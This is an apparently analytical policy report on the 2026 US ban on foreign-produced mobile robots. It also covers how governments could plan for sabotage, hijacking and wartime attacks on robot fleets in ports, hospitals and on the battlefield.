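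The test measures cost, but the parts that matter most for security can be cheap. A robot with $14,000 of American motors and metalwork would pass even if its main computer and radio came from China. A separate rule has blocked some of these parts since 13 October. According to Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), the FCC refuses devices containing certain chips from companies on the list, and it has already blocked two products over chips from a Huawei subsidiary. The rule doesn't cover chips from other companies.

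Lawyers also disagree about whether an exemption for mass-market goods carries over from the purchasing rules. If it does, American-assembled robots could skip the 65% test. Emerson Alden, a researcher at a think tank that supports the ban, argues that the exemption doesn't carry over because it applies only to government purchases. In *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots*, Alden asks the FCC to confirm this.

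| Robot | Can the maker sell it in the US without a special exemption? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new humanoid model built in China | No | Foreign-produced |
| The Unitree G1 in its existing, authorised form | Yes | The FCC authorised it before 28 July |
| A new humanoid assembled in Ohio with 45% American parts | No | It fails the 65% test |
| A Chinese-designed robot built in the US with 70% American parts | Yes, after the usual radio authorisation | The place of design doesn't count |
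| A fixed factory arm built in China | Yes, after any authorisation it needs | The definition excludes fixed robots |
| The same arm on a new wheeled base | No | It moves on the ground |

Excluding fixed arms makes some sense if the concern is spying, because an arm bolted to the floor can't carry a camera around a building. But intruders can also disable or hijack an arm over a network, so the exclusion makes less sense if the concern is sabotage.

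#### Robots that the FCC had already authorised

The ban doesn't affect purchases by the federal government or robots that people already own. Makers can also keep importing and selling models that the FCC authorised earlier.

Since December 2025, FCC rules have stopped makers from modifying equipment on the Covered List, and Sidley explains that this would have blocked even security patches. The FCC therefore issued a waiver on the day of the ban that allows software and firmware updates until at least 1 January 2029. A warehouse that buys an authorised foreign robot now and expects to use it for eight years can't be sure of getting patches for most of that time.

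The waiver doesn't cover hardware, so a maker needs separate permission to add a security chip or a wired emergency stop to an authorised robot. *Covered List Roundup* reports that the FCC granted the first such permission for a robot in October. The ban could keep older designs on sale while blocking safer replacements.

### Two sets of reasons

The determination claims that attackers could use foreign robots to spy on Americans, or could take control of the robots. It separately claims that relying on foreign suppliers could disrupt the economy and national security, for example if a supplier stopped deliveries.

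K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) lists three incidents that the determination cites for the cyber claim:

- In early 2026, someone could reach thousands of home robots, including their cameras and maps. The details match the DJI Romo flaw.
- In September 2025, researchers published an attack that could spread between Unitree robots.
- In April 2025, a report described a possible backdoor in foreign-made robot dogs, which matches the remote-access service in Unitree's Go1.

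All three incidents were real, and they are good evidence that connected robots are badly protected, but weaker evidence that foreign production is the cause. The American company SharkNinja made the same kind of mistake as DJI, and the careless programming behind the second incident can happen in any country. Only the Go1 case involves a maker's access to its customers' robots, and there is no proof that Unitree used that access to spy.

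Supporters of restrictions sometimes claim more than the evidence supports. Michael Robbins, who heads the robotics and drone trade group AUVSI, told Congress in July that Chinese robots were mapping, surveilling and collecting audio, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security*. The researchers who examined Unitree's G1 could confirm only that it sent status reports.

The supply-chain claim has better data to support it. AUVSI (2026) says that Chinese companies shipped roughly 90% of the world's humanoids in 2025, and that Chinese robotics subsidies exceeded $20 billion over two years. But in the same testimony, AUVSI says China supplied only about 4% of US industrial robot imports in 2024, worth roughly $30 million. American dependence on Chinese humanoids is mostly a forecast, except in research laboratories, where Unitree's robots are already standard.

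The two claims call for different remedies. A country worried about hijacking should find out how well a robot is protected and who can send it updates. One worried about supply should make sure it can build robots and spare parts at home or get them from several friendly countries. The 65% test does almost nothing to prevent hijacking. It helps secure supply, although it treats a motor from Japan the same as one from China.

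### What a company must prove to get an exemption

A foreign-produced robot can still enter the market if the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, grants it a Conditional Approval. Companies have until 1 January 2028 to apply.

Husqvarna, the Swedish maker of robot lawnmowers, received the first FCC conditional approval for robots. The FCC (2026) announced on 9 September that the approval covered four mower models. These should reach American shops in 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Husqvarna Wins U.S. Nod For Foreign-made Robotic Mowers* (2026). ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots, received an approval on 18 September, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*.

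Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) describes five more conditional approvals from October. The approved products include a floor cleaner from Matic, a California company, and every automated guided vehicle made by T-Robotics of South Korea. Matic needed approval even though it is American, because the ban depends on where a robot is made.

By the end of October, 13 robot makers had approval, according to *US-Saugroboter-Bann* (Schock, 2026), an article on a German smart-home blog that uses AI to help write its articles. Matic was the only vacuum maker among them. The big Chinese brands Roborock, Dreame and Ecovacs were missing, but it isn't clear whether the department had refused them or they hadn't applied.

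#### Factories get more attention than firmware

Applicants must describe their owners, their supply chain, and the country where engineers designed the robot and wrote its software. They must also submit a plan for moving production to the United States, with figures for new jobs, factory space and investment. A company officer certifies the application. Sidley says the plan becomes the benchmark for quarterly reports. A company that breaks its commitments can lose the approval and the right to apply again.

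The security requirements are much vaguer. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) says the department looks closely at national security risk, supply chains and manufacturing plans. Taft's *Robotics and Power Equipment Manufacturers Face Expanded FCC National Security Review Requirements* advises applicants to gather cybersecurity information, but this is a law firm's advice, not a published requirement. None of these firms describes a compulsory penetration test or security standard. K&L Gates considers the process closer to a manufacturing commitment than a technical audit.

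Each approval is still formally a security decision. ExecutiveGov's *FCC Removes 4 Drones From Covered List After DOW Approval* reports that each approval means the department found that the product poses no unacceptable risk. The robot approvals also have no end date as long as the company keeps to its production plan and passes "updated vetting", which could mean anything from a questionnaire to a full teardown.

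Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) reports that the average review time across all product types had fallen from 40 days to 24 by late November. By then 71 companies had approvals and had promised $4.4 billion in investment and 4,700 jobs. A reviewer could run a decent test in 24 days, so speed alone doesn't prove that the reviews are shallow.

The government could require basic cloud and emergency-stop tests without slowing the process much. Until the department publishes what it tests, a buyer should treat a Conditional Approval only as permission to sell the robot, and should do the security checks separately.

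### Tariffs and the defence bill

The Commerce Department opened a separate investigation in September 2025 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Besides mobile robots, it covered equipment such as machine tools, industrial ovens and laser cutters, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks*.

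The investigation ended on 28 October 2026 with the White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026). President Trump agreed that these imports threaten national security but imposed no tariffs. He ordered talks with trading partners, and officials must report on them within 180 days (by about 26 April 2027). Tariffs, quotas and a programme to encourage American production remain possible.

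Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026) reports that Commerce also found cybersecurity risks in equipment from certain foreign entities. A tariff would be a poor remedy for those risks, because it raises the price of secure and insecure robots by the same percentage. It could also leave buyers with less money to spend on security.

Congress has considered a narrower measure, the GUARD Act, which would direct security agencies to review humanoid and four-legged robots from adversary countries for the Covered List. Representatives John Moolenaar and Jay Obernolte unveiled the bill on 3 June. Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026) quotes Moolenaar as saying that Chinese robots contain backdoors that attackers could use for espionage.

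Chen (2026) reported in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* that part of the proposal went into the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, which the House of Representatives had passed by 23 July. Section 163 would stop the military from buying, leasing or using humanoids linked to countries such as China, Russia and Iran. According to VietTimes' *Hạ viện Mỹ thông qua dự luật cấm quân đội sử dụng*, the House left out the Covered List review. The Senate also has to agree to the final text.

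The FCC's decision five days later went much further than the GUARD Act in the civilian market. It covered vacuums and warehouse robots as well as humanoids, and it applied to every foreign country. Section 163 would still fill a gap, because the FCC's ban doesn't limit what the military buys.

### Is a country-based ban justified?

#### Makers that answer to a rival government

Testing a robot before sale cannot protect its owner if a government can order the maker to send a harmful update. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. In *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), Robert Little, a former robotics strategist at the components firm Novanta, says the likely reason for restricting more than a few named companies is the Chinese government's authority over companies operating in China.

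Alden adds that forcing makers to store data in the United States would not be enough, since a maker could still disable or steer the robots. This objection is sound and applies to any maker that a hostile government can give orders to.

But the argument is about who controls the maker, while the US ban depends on where the factory is. A Chinese company could build robots in Texas from mostly American parts, sell them without an exemption, and send them updates from China. Meanwhile, a Swedish lawnmower company needed the Department of War's permission. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* confirms that a robot designed by a foreign company but produced in the United States may fall outside the ban. An American factory would give the authorities staff to question and assets to seize after an attack, but it wouldn't stop a harmful update.

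A robot rule modeled on the Commerce Department's existing rule for connected cars would have addressed the danger of hostile makers more directly. The car rule restricts software with links to China or Russia starting in model year 2027, and connectivity hardware with such links starting in 2030.

#### Flaws in American robots

Where a robot is made is a poor indicator of how well it resists other attackers. Ghost Robotics is an American company, yet anyone on the internal Wi-Fi of its Vision 60 robot could take control without logging in. The ban does nothing about such flaws in a robot that passes the 65% test.

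Supporters of the ban can answer that an American maker has no rival government behind it and that American courts can hold it responsible. This is a good reason to trust the maker's intentions, but foreign spies can exploit a careless American company's mistakes just as criminals can. A country therefore needs a security test for all robots, in addition to any rule about who makes them. Some supporters seem to want a test too. In the FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026), a collection of favourable reactions, the America First Policy Institute says no foreign-produced robot should enter the market without meeting the highest security standards, though it doesn't ask the same of American robots.

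Several of the companies quoted there, including Boston Dynamics and Standard Bots, compete with the makers of the robots that the ban keeps out, so they would benefit from the ban whether or not they are right about the security risks.

#### Acting before the robots are everywhere

Robbins argues that restricting a technology costs more as people buy more of it. If replacing a humanoid costs $20,000, replacing 5,000 would cost $100 million and replacing 500,000 would cost $10 billion. The United States waited too long to restrict Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, and Congress provided about $5 billion to help smaller carriers remove it.

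This argument is strong for humanoids, which few American companies depend on yet, but weaker for robot vacuums, because the ban doesn't remove the ones already in millions of homes.

A ban can reduce imports without creating a domestic replacement, as happened with drones in the United States. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60% to 70% in a year after the government listed DJI. But Georg Stieler, a robotics adviser, told Demaitre that the United States still has no competitive mass-market maker of consumer drones, and that the American company Skydio left that market in 2023. Stieler also warns that China produces more than 90% of the world's rare-earth permanent magnets, which robot motors need. The ban doesn't list components separately, so it leaves that dependence in place and gives China a way to retaliate.

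#### Allies and researchers

Companies from Sweden, India and South Korea got permission within weeks, which partly answers the complaint that the ban catches friendly countries. They also had to promise to move production to the United States, which has little to do with whether their robots are safe from hackers. AUVSI had asked Congress to protect allies in any future listing of robots, but it praised the FCC's decision even though the decision has no general exemption for them.

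The ban's effect on research is a more serious concern, because American laboratories rely on cheap Unitree robots. Stieler expects the ban to slow American work on robot AI by cutting off future low-cost models before comparable Western ones exist. Alden calls such worries unfounded, since an organisation can still import up to 4,000 robots of each new model for testing and development. He supports an FCC proposal to cut that limit to 40. Forty robots are plenty for most university laboratories and for anyone looking for security flaws, but a company that trains AI models on data from hundreds of robots would have trouble.

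#### Robots already on sale

The ban's most obvious weakness is that Americans can still buy the G1, the robot that much of the evidence against Chinese humanoids comes from. Removing authorised models immediately would have punished owners who followed the rules and left them without spare parts. But making continued sales conditional on fixing known flaws would have been reasonable.

Pillsbury reports that the FCC has proposed going further and ending the import and sale of some foreign "military-grade" drones that it had previously approved. A company planning to buy authorised foreign robots over several years should allow for the possibility that sales will stop partway through.

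### How other governments draw the line

China, Britain and Lithuania have faced similar choices with other connected equipment, and each chose a different test.

In 2021 China's military reportedly barred Tesla cars from its sites because of their cameras. Later that year, new rules required companies to store important car data, including location data from sensitive military areas, in China and to pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. Tesla set up local data storage and kept selling cars in China. These restrictions limit spying while keeping the product on the market, but storing data locally doesn't stop a maker from sending its machines a harmful command.

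In November 2022, Britain told government departments to stop installing surveillance cameras at sensitive sites if the manufacturer was subject to China's National Intelligence Law, and not to connect such cameras to their core networks. This rule fits the concern about hostile manufacturers much more closely than the American ban does, and it doesn't affect allies. Households and private companies can still decide which cameras to use.

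In November 2024, Lithuania passed a law that bars Chinese companies, and those from other countries it considers a threat, from remotely controlling larger solar, wind and battery installations. Owners can keep Chinese hardware if they cut off the companies' remote access.

| Government | Equipment | What decides whether it is allowed | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | New mobile robots | Place of production and cost of parts | Insecure American robots; models already authorised |
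| China | Connected cars | Where the data goes and where the car drives | Harmful commands from the maker |
| Britain | Cameras at sensitive government sites | Whether Chinese intelligence law binds the maker | Private buyers; insecure cameras from elsewhere |
| Lithuania | Larger solar, wind and battery installations | Whether a company from a hostile country can control it remotely | Hidden access that nobody has found |

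The British test is the easiest to copy for robots. A government can apply it immediately to military bases, power stations and ministries, where a spying or hijacked robot would do the most damage, without having to decide which robot vacuums people may use at home.

Lithuania's approach is attractive for everything else, because it would let buyers keep cheap hardware. But it would be harder to apply to robots than to solar installations, because robots need frequent updates. A trusted domestic company would have to receive each update from the maker, check it and pass it on. Checking ordinary code is slow and expensive, and nobody can yet reliably find a backdoor in the weights of an AI model.

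## National planning for sabotage and wartime hijacking of robots

Import rules cover only the robots a country has yet to buy. A government also has to plan for foreign robots already at work, domestic robots with flaws, and the robots its armed forces use. The recovery steps for a single site depend on borrowed staff, spare parts and specialists. If hundreds of sites lose their robots at the same time, they will compete for all three.

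### Estimating what a country would lose

A planner starts by counting robots by site and function, because a national total doesn't show how much harm a stoppage would do. A week without 20 robots that carry blood samples would do far more harm than a week without 200 floor cleaners. The planner then identifies which robots share a cloud service, component or software version, since those can fail together. Brand names are a poor guide to these shared dependencies, as the refrigeration failures at rival French supermarket chains showed.

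Sometimes only a test can show whether a manufacturer has remote access to a machine. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, examined a Chinese-made Yutong bus inside a mine, away from outside signals. It found that the manufacturer had remote access for updates and could in theory stop the bus.

Suppose a country has four container ports, with the following robots:

| Port | Containers a day | Robots | Containers moved by robots each day | Maker |
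|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4,000 | 120 carriers | 3,600 | A |
| East | 3,000 | 60 carriers | 1,800 | A |
| South | 2,000 | 40 carriers | 1,000 | B |
| West | 1,000 | 80 floor cleaners | 0 | C |

A flaw in maker C's robots would stop more than a quarter of the country's port robots but delay no containers. A flaw in maker A's robots would affect 54% of all container traffic. If makers A and B use the same navigation software, a flaw in that software would affect 64%. A register that lists only brands would not show that the two makers share software.

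The planner can then estimate the backlog:

backlog = containers moved by robots each day × (1 − share that people can take over) × days stopped

Suppose an attacker stops maker A's robots for ten days, drivers with ordinary trucks take over a quarter of the work, and ships keep arriving. The backlog reaches 27,000 containers at North and 13,500 at East. If each port then works 10% above its normal rate, North needs 68 days to catch up and East needs 45. If drivers can take over half the work instead of a quarter, North needs only 45 days. Giving the two ports separate servers, keys and update schedules could keep one of them working.

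A cyberattack can stop a port even if nobody hijacks a machine. In November 2023 the port operator DP World disconnected its Australian terminals from the internet after a network break-in, and trucks couldn't collect containers for about three days. The company handled roughly 40% of Australia's container trade.

#### Is it worse if the robots stop or if they attack?

Suppose the attacker makes ten of North's carriers crash before staff cut the power. Losing those ten would delay about 300 containers a day. But the port would stop the other 110 until someone could show they were safe, so hostile movement leads to the same stoppage, plus wreckage and possibly deaths. Hostile movement is also harder to carry out than a stoppage, because the attacker has to steer the machines and get past their safety limits. A port should therefore plan its reserves around a stoppage and rely mainly on barriers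 against hostile movement, since automated terminals can keep people out of the driving area.

Hospitals can't fence their robots off from patients. Suppose 50 hospitals like the one in the earlier example each have 40 robots, and each robot makes 30 deliveries a day. If all the robots stop, porters have to make 60,000 extra deliveries a day. At 15 minutes each, that requires 1,875 extra porters working eight-hour shifts. One hospital might find the 38 it needs through an agency, but 50 hospitals probably couldn't all do so on the same day.

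For hospitals, a stoppage of robots is a larger national burden than a hijacking, although a hijacked robot is the more urgent danger to people nearby. An attacker could also use a hijacking to cause a stoppage. If a video showed a hijacked robot hitting a patient, hospitals across the country might stop using theirs. Health ministries should decide in advance what evidence would allow unaffected robots to keep working.

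### What Volt Typhoon does and doesn't show about robots

The best-documented case of hackers preparing for a future crisis is that of Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies link to the Chinese government. CISA's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a joint advisory from February 2024, says the agencies believe the group was seeking access to computer networks that would let it disrupt or destroy infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict.

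Volt Typhoon had gone undetected in some networks for more than five years, according to OODA Loop's *US Says China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers ‘Pre-Positioning’ for Cyberattacks Against Critical Infrastructure* (2024). The Washington Times (2026) reports that investigators found the group mainly in communications, energy, transport and water networks in the continental United States and on Guam, which has large American military bases.

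China denies involvement. The agencies inferred the group's purpose partly from its targets, many of which had little value for ordinary spying. The official wording had become stronger by 2026, when a web page for CISA's CI Fortify programme stated that Chinese hackers had placed malware and access points that could "disrupt and destroy" control systems. Investigations at the affected organisations support the claim about access. There is no public case of Volt Typhoon causing physical damage, so its ability to do so is harder to judge.

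The group's methods would work against robot fleets. The group often used stolen logins and tools already on the computers it broke into, which left little malware to find. A fleet server also accepts commands from anyone with a valid login. The hackers used old routers that no longer received updates, and many robots will also outlast their software support. CISA advises organisations to plan for the end of a product's supported life. A government could do this for robots by requiring a retirement date in every public purchase.

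Hiding in an individual robot for five years would be harder. Operators reinstall, move and replace robots much more often than they replace a water pump, and a hidden program would have to survive these changes. A state would do better to keep its access in the maker's cloud or update service, and a state that can give the maker orders may not need to break in. For now, robots are also less attractive targets than power or water because few essential services would fail without them, but that will change as ports and hospitals automate.

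### Robots on the battlefield

Ukraine already depends on ground robots. They carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) cites a report that the robots delivered up to 90% of supplies to front-line positions around Pokrovsk. An enemy who stopped them could leave soldiers without food and ammunition.

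Some robots also fight. *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) reports a Ukrainian army corps' claim that one robot with a machine gun held off a Russian advance for 45 days. When a robot works alone, nobody is there to press a stop button, so its operators depend on the radio link to regain control.

#### Jamming and false commands

Jamming drowns out the operator's signal with radio noise. Kirichenko writes that ground robots are harder to jam than aerial drones. They can also stop and wait for the signal to return, though a stationary robot near the front is an easy target.

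A robot's programmed response to a lost signal can be a weakness. The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* describes a Ukrainian unit that faced Russian drones programmed to turn back when jammed. The unit switched its jammer on and off to keep a drone circling until it ran out of fuel. A ground robot that always drives home when it loses contact could lead the enemy to its operators.

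The unit also sent false commands while posing as the drone's operator. For a time it used a built-in command to disconnect and reconnect. The drone disconnected, failed to reconnect and fell to the ground. Authenticating every command should stop this kind of attack. The unit's commander says a method can stop working overnight when Russian engineers change a drone's programming or hardware, so an army also needs to be able to update its robots quickly.

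Public evidence of hijacking is much stronger for aerial drones than for ground robots. Ground robots may be easier to attack physically than to hijack. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated the assault.

One response to jamming is to let the machine finish its task alone. Some Russian drones can steer themselves to a target a pilot has selected, even after the link fails. The same approach would help a supply robot finish its route, but it is more dangerous on an armed robot because the operator can't call off an attack without a link.

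Ukraine's use of many different robot models gives it some protection against a shared flaw. Soha's *Ukraine tung vũ khí đáng sợ*, a Vietnamese report that draws on research by the Jamestown Foundation, counts at least 200 models from about 40 domestic makers. A flaw in one model's software would leave most of the others working. But the makers use commercial parts, so different models may contain the same radio or computer. An army should therefore record each robot's components as well as its model.

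#### Captured robots

In 2022 a Moscow think tank offered a million roubles to anyone who captured an intact THeMIS, an Estonian-made ground robot that Ukraine was using. A captured robot can hold video, maps, radio settings, encryption keys and AI models. The enemy could use the maps to find supply points and study the models to learn how to fool them.

Each robot needs its own key so that the army can cancel it without affecting the other robots. The robot should also encrypt its storage, keep as little route history as possible and erase its keys when someone opens the case. The army can't count on sending an erase command after a capture, since the enemy can block the signal.

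The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency identified 37 foreign-made components in Kometa modules, which help Russian drones resist interference with satellite navigation. Sanctions officials can use a list of these components to decide which exports to restrict.

#### What the weapons audits found

American audits cover weapons in general, so they are only indirect evidence about ground robots. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, rated 6 of 12 systems survivable in combat, 2 partly survivable and 4 not. Vulnerability to cyberattack was the main reason for the failures. The survivable share was 50%, compared with 30% over the previous nine years, but 12 systems are too few to show a trend. If the true rate were still 30%, at least 6 of 12 systems would be rated survivable about 12% of the time.

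An earlier result is more relevant to robots that depend on radio. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E found that relatively simple cyberattacks by radio had critically disrupted missions.

Programmes meant to deliver weapons quickly often leave cyber testing until late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, examined 19 such programmes. Only four had completed, or planned to complete, the key cybersecurity assessments before moving to the next stage. The previous year's figure was three of 12.

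Independent oversight has also shrunk. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that a 2025 order cut the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) from 126 civilian posts to 30. In February 2026, the office's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 rapid programmes. Small ground robots bought quickly could easily get less scrutiny than these expensive weapons.

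Armies can require cybersecurity tests in their contracts. GAO (2021) found that some weapons contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them, and contractors are responsible only for what the contract contains.

### The planning tools

Governments already use most of these tools for other equipment:

| Tool | Who has adopted or proposed something similar | Main weakness |
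|---|---|---|
| Exposure register | The US registers drones; EU countries must identify critical organisations | A stolen register shows an attacker where to strike |
| Rules for sensitive sites | Britain, for cameras; the US House of Representatives, for military humanoids | Rules based on nationality miss insecure domestic robots |
| Mandatory incident reports | The EU, for makers and essential services; a 2022 US law, once its detailed rules take effect | Nobody can report an intrusion they haven't noticed |
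| Exercises | The US armed forces, and many countries' cybersecurity agencies | Organisers may exclude the most important systems |
| Reserve manual capacity | Power companies and hospitals, as part of emergency planning | Staff lose skills they don't use |
| Government-ordered remote shutdown | No government appears to have adopted it for robots generally | An attacker could use it to stop every robot |

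A register of robots should come first, because a government can't target the other measures without one. Splitting the details between sites and makers would limit what a thief could learn from a single break-in. Sites can report how many robots they have, what the robots do and which software versions they run, while makers keep the component lists and answer official queries within a day.

Rules for sensitive sites can then cover robots that are already installed. A government could require these robots, including domestically made models, to pass a security test by a set deadline or be removed.

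Incident reports are most useful when they reveal a pattern. One frozen delivery robot looks like a fault, but the same failure at 30 hospitals within an hour deserves an investigation. Sites should therefore have to report any unexplained stoppage that affects several robots at once, even if nobody suspects an attack.

#### Rehearsing without the robots

There is some evidence that preparation improves reporting. During US Navy exercises, DOT&E's assessors saw ships report more of the simulated cyber incidents. They credit specialist teams on board and the response plans those teams had handed out beforehand. DOT&E doesn't describe a comparison group, so it is unclear how much the plans alone helped. Other military exercises revealed gaps in how the armed forces deployed cyber defence teams and shared intelligence.

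A port can run a more direct test by switching its robots off for one eight-hour shift. At North, this would delay about 900 containers if drivers took over a quarter of the work, and the port could clear the backlog in just over two days. The exercise would also show whether drivers could do that much of the work.

In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within hours, partly by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. A fully automated port may have no such manual fallback. To raise the drivers' share of the work at North from a quarter to half, the port would need about 30 more trucks and 90 drivers over three shifts, assuming a truck moves as many containers a day as a robot. It would also need lanes where people can drive safely.

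#### Remote shutdown

A remote shutdown command seems useful when hijacked robots are hurting people, and remote locking has worked against thieves. After Russian forces took farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol in 2022, someone locked the machines remotely, and the thieves couldn't start them.

A national stop command is a flawed defence against hijackers because an intruder with root access can make a robot ignore it. The government could then stop every robot except the hijacked ones. An attacker who steals the command can also cause the nationwide stoppage that the planner most wants to prevent. The Ukrainian unit's use of the drones' reconnect command shows how an enemy can turn a legitimate function into a weapon.

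It is safer for the government to issue an order and have people at each site carry it out. US authorities did this on 11 September 2001, when they told civilian aircraft to land and the pilots complied. This approach is slower, and it won't work at sites with no staff. If a government wants a remote command for those sites, it should require approval from two separate organisations, use different keys for each region and limit each order to one robot model. The command should go to the robot's separate safety controller, and someone at the site should be able to restart the robot with a physical key.

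### Why it is hard to name the attacker

If every robot from one maker froze after an update, the cause could be a programmer's mistake, a criminal with a stolen signing key, or a government order to the maker. In all three cases, the robots would record that they had installed an update with a valid signature. Accidents on this scale do happen, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

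Tracing the connection may not help either. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) reports that CISA and its foreign partners warned of Chinese state hackers working through hijacked home and small-office devices. One such network, Raptor Train, infected more than 200,000 devices. An investigator who traces an attack to someone's home router may have found only another victim. Hijacked household robots could hide attackers in the same way.

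States can also imitate criminals. The NotPetya malware of 2017 demanded a ransom, but paying it didn't recover the victims' files. The American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military about eight months later. Once researchers publish a robot flaw, an attack that uses it reveals almost nothing about the attacker's identity.

Timing is better evidence, but it can mislead. Suppose a planner initially sees a 5% chance that state sabotage caused a fleet-wide stoppage. If the stoppage happens on the first day of a military crisis, and such timing is 30 times as likely with sabotage as with any other cause, the chance rises to about 61%. That is enough to put other ports on alert, but a government that retaliated would still have a 39% chance of punishing the wrong party. A third country might even sabotage the fleet that day to provoke a conflict.

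Investigators could use the maker's records to tell a mistake from tampering, because the records should show who changed the code, built the update and approved it. But the maker may be a suspect or be in the suspected country. A government can require makers to deposit copies of these records with an independent organisation before each update goes out. A dishonest maker could still falsify them, but only before the attack, without knowing what investigators would later find on the robots.

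Ports and hospitals can stop unsafe robots, switch to manual work and rebuild the software without knowing who was responsible for an attack, so they shouldn't wait to find out. Sanctions or a military response require much stronger evidence, which a government can take months to gather.
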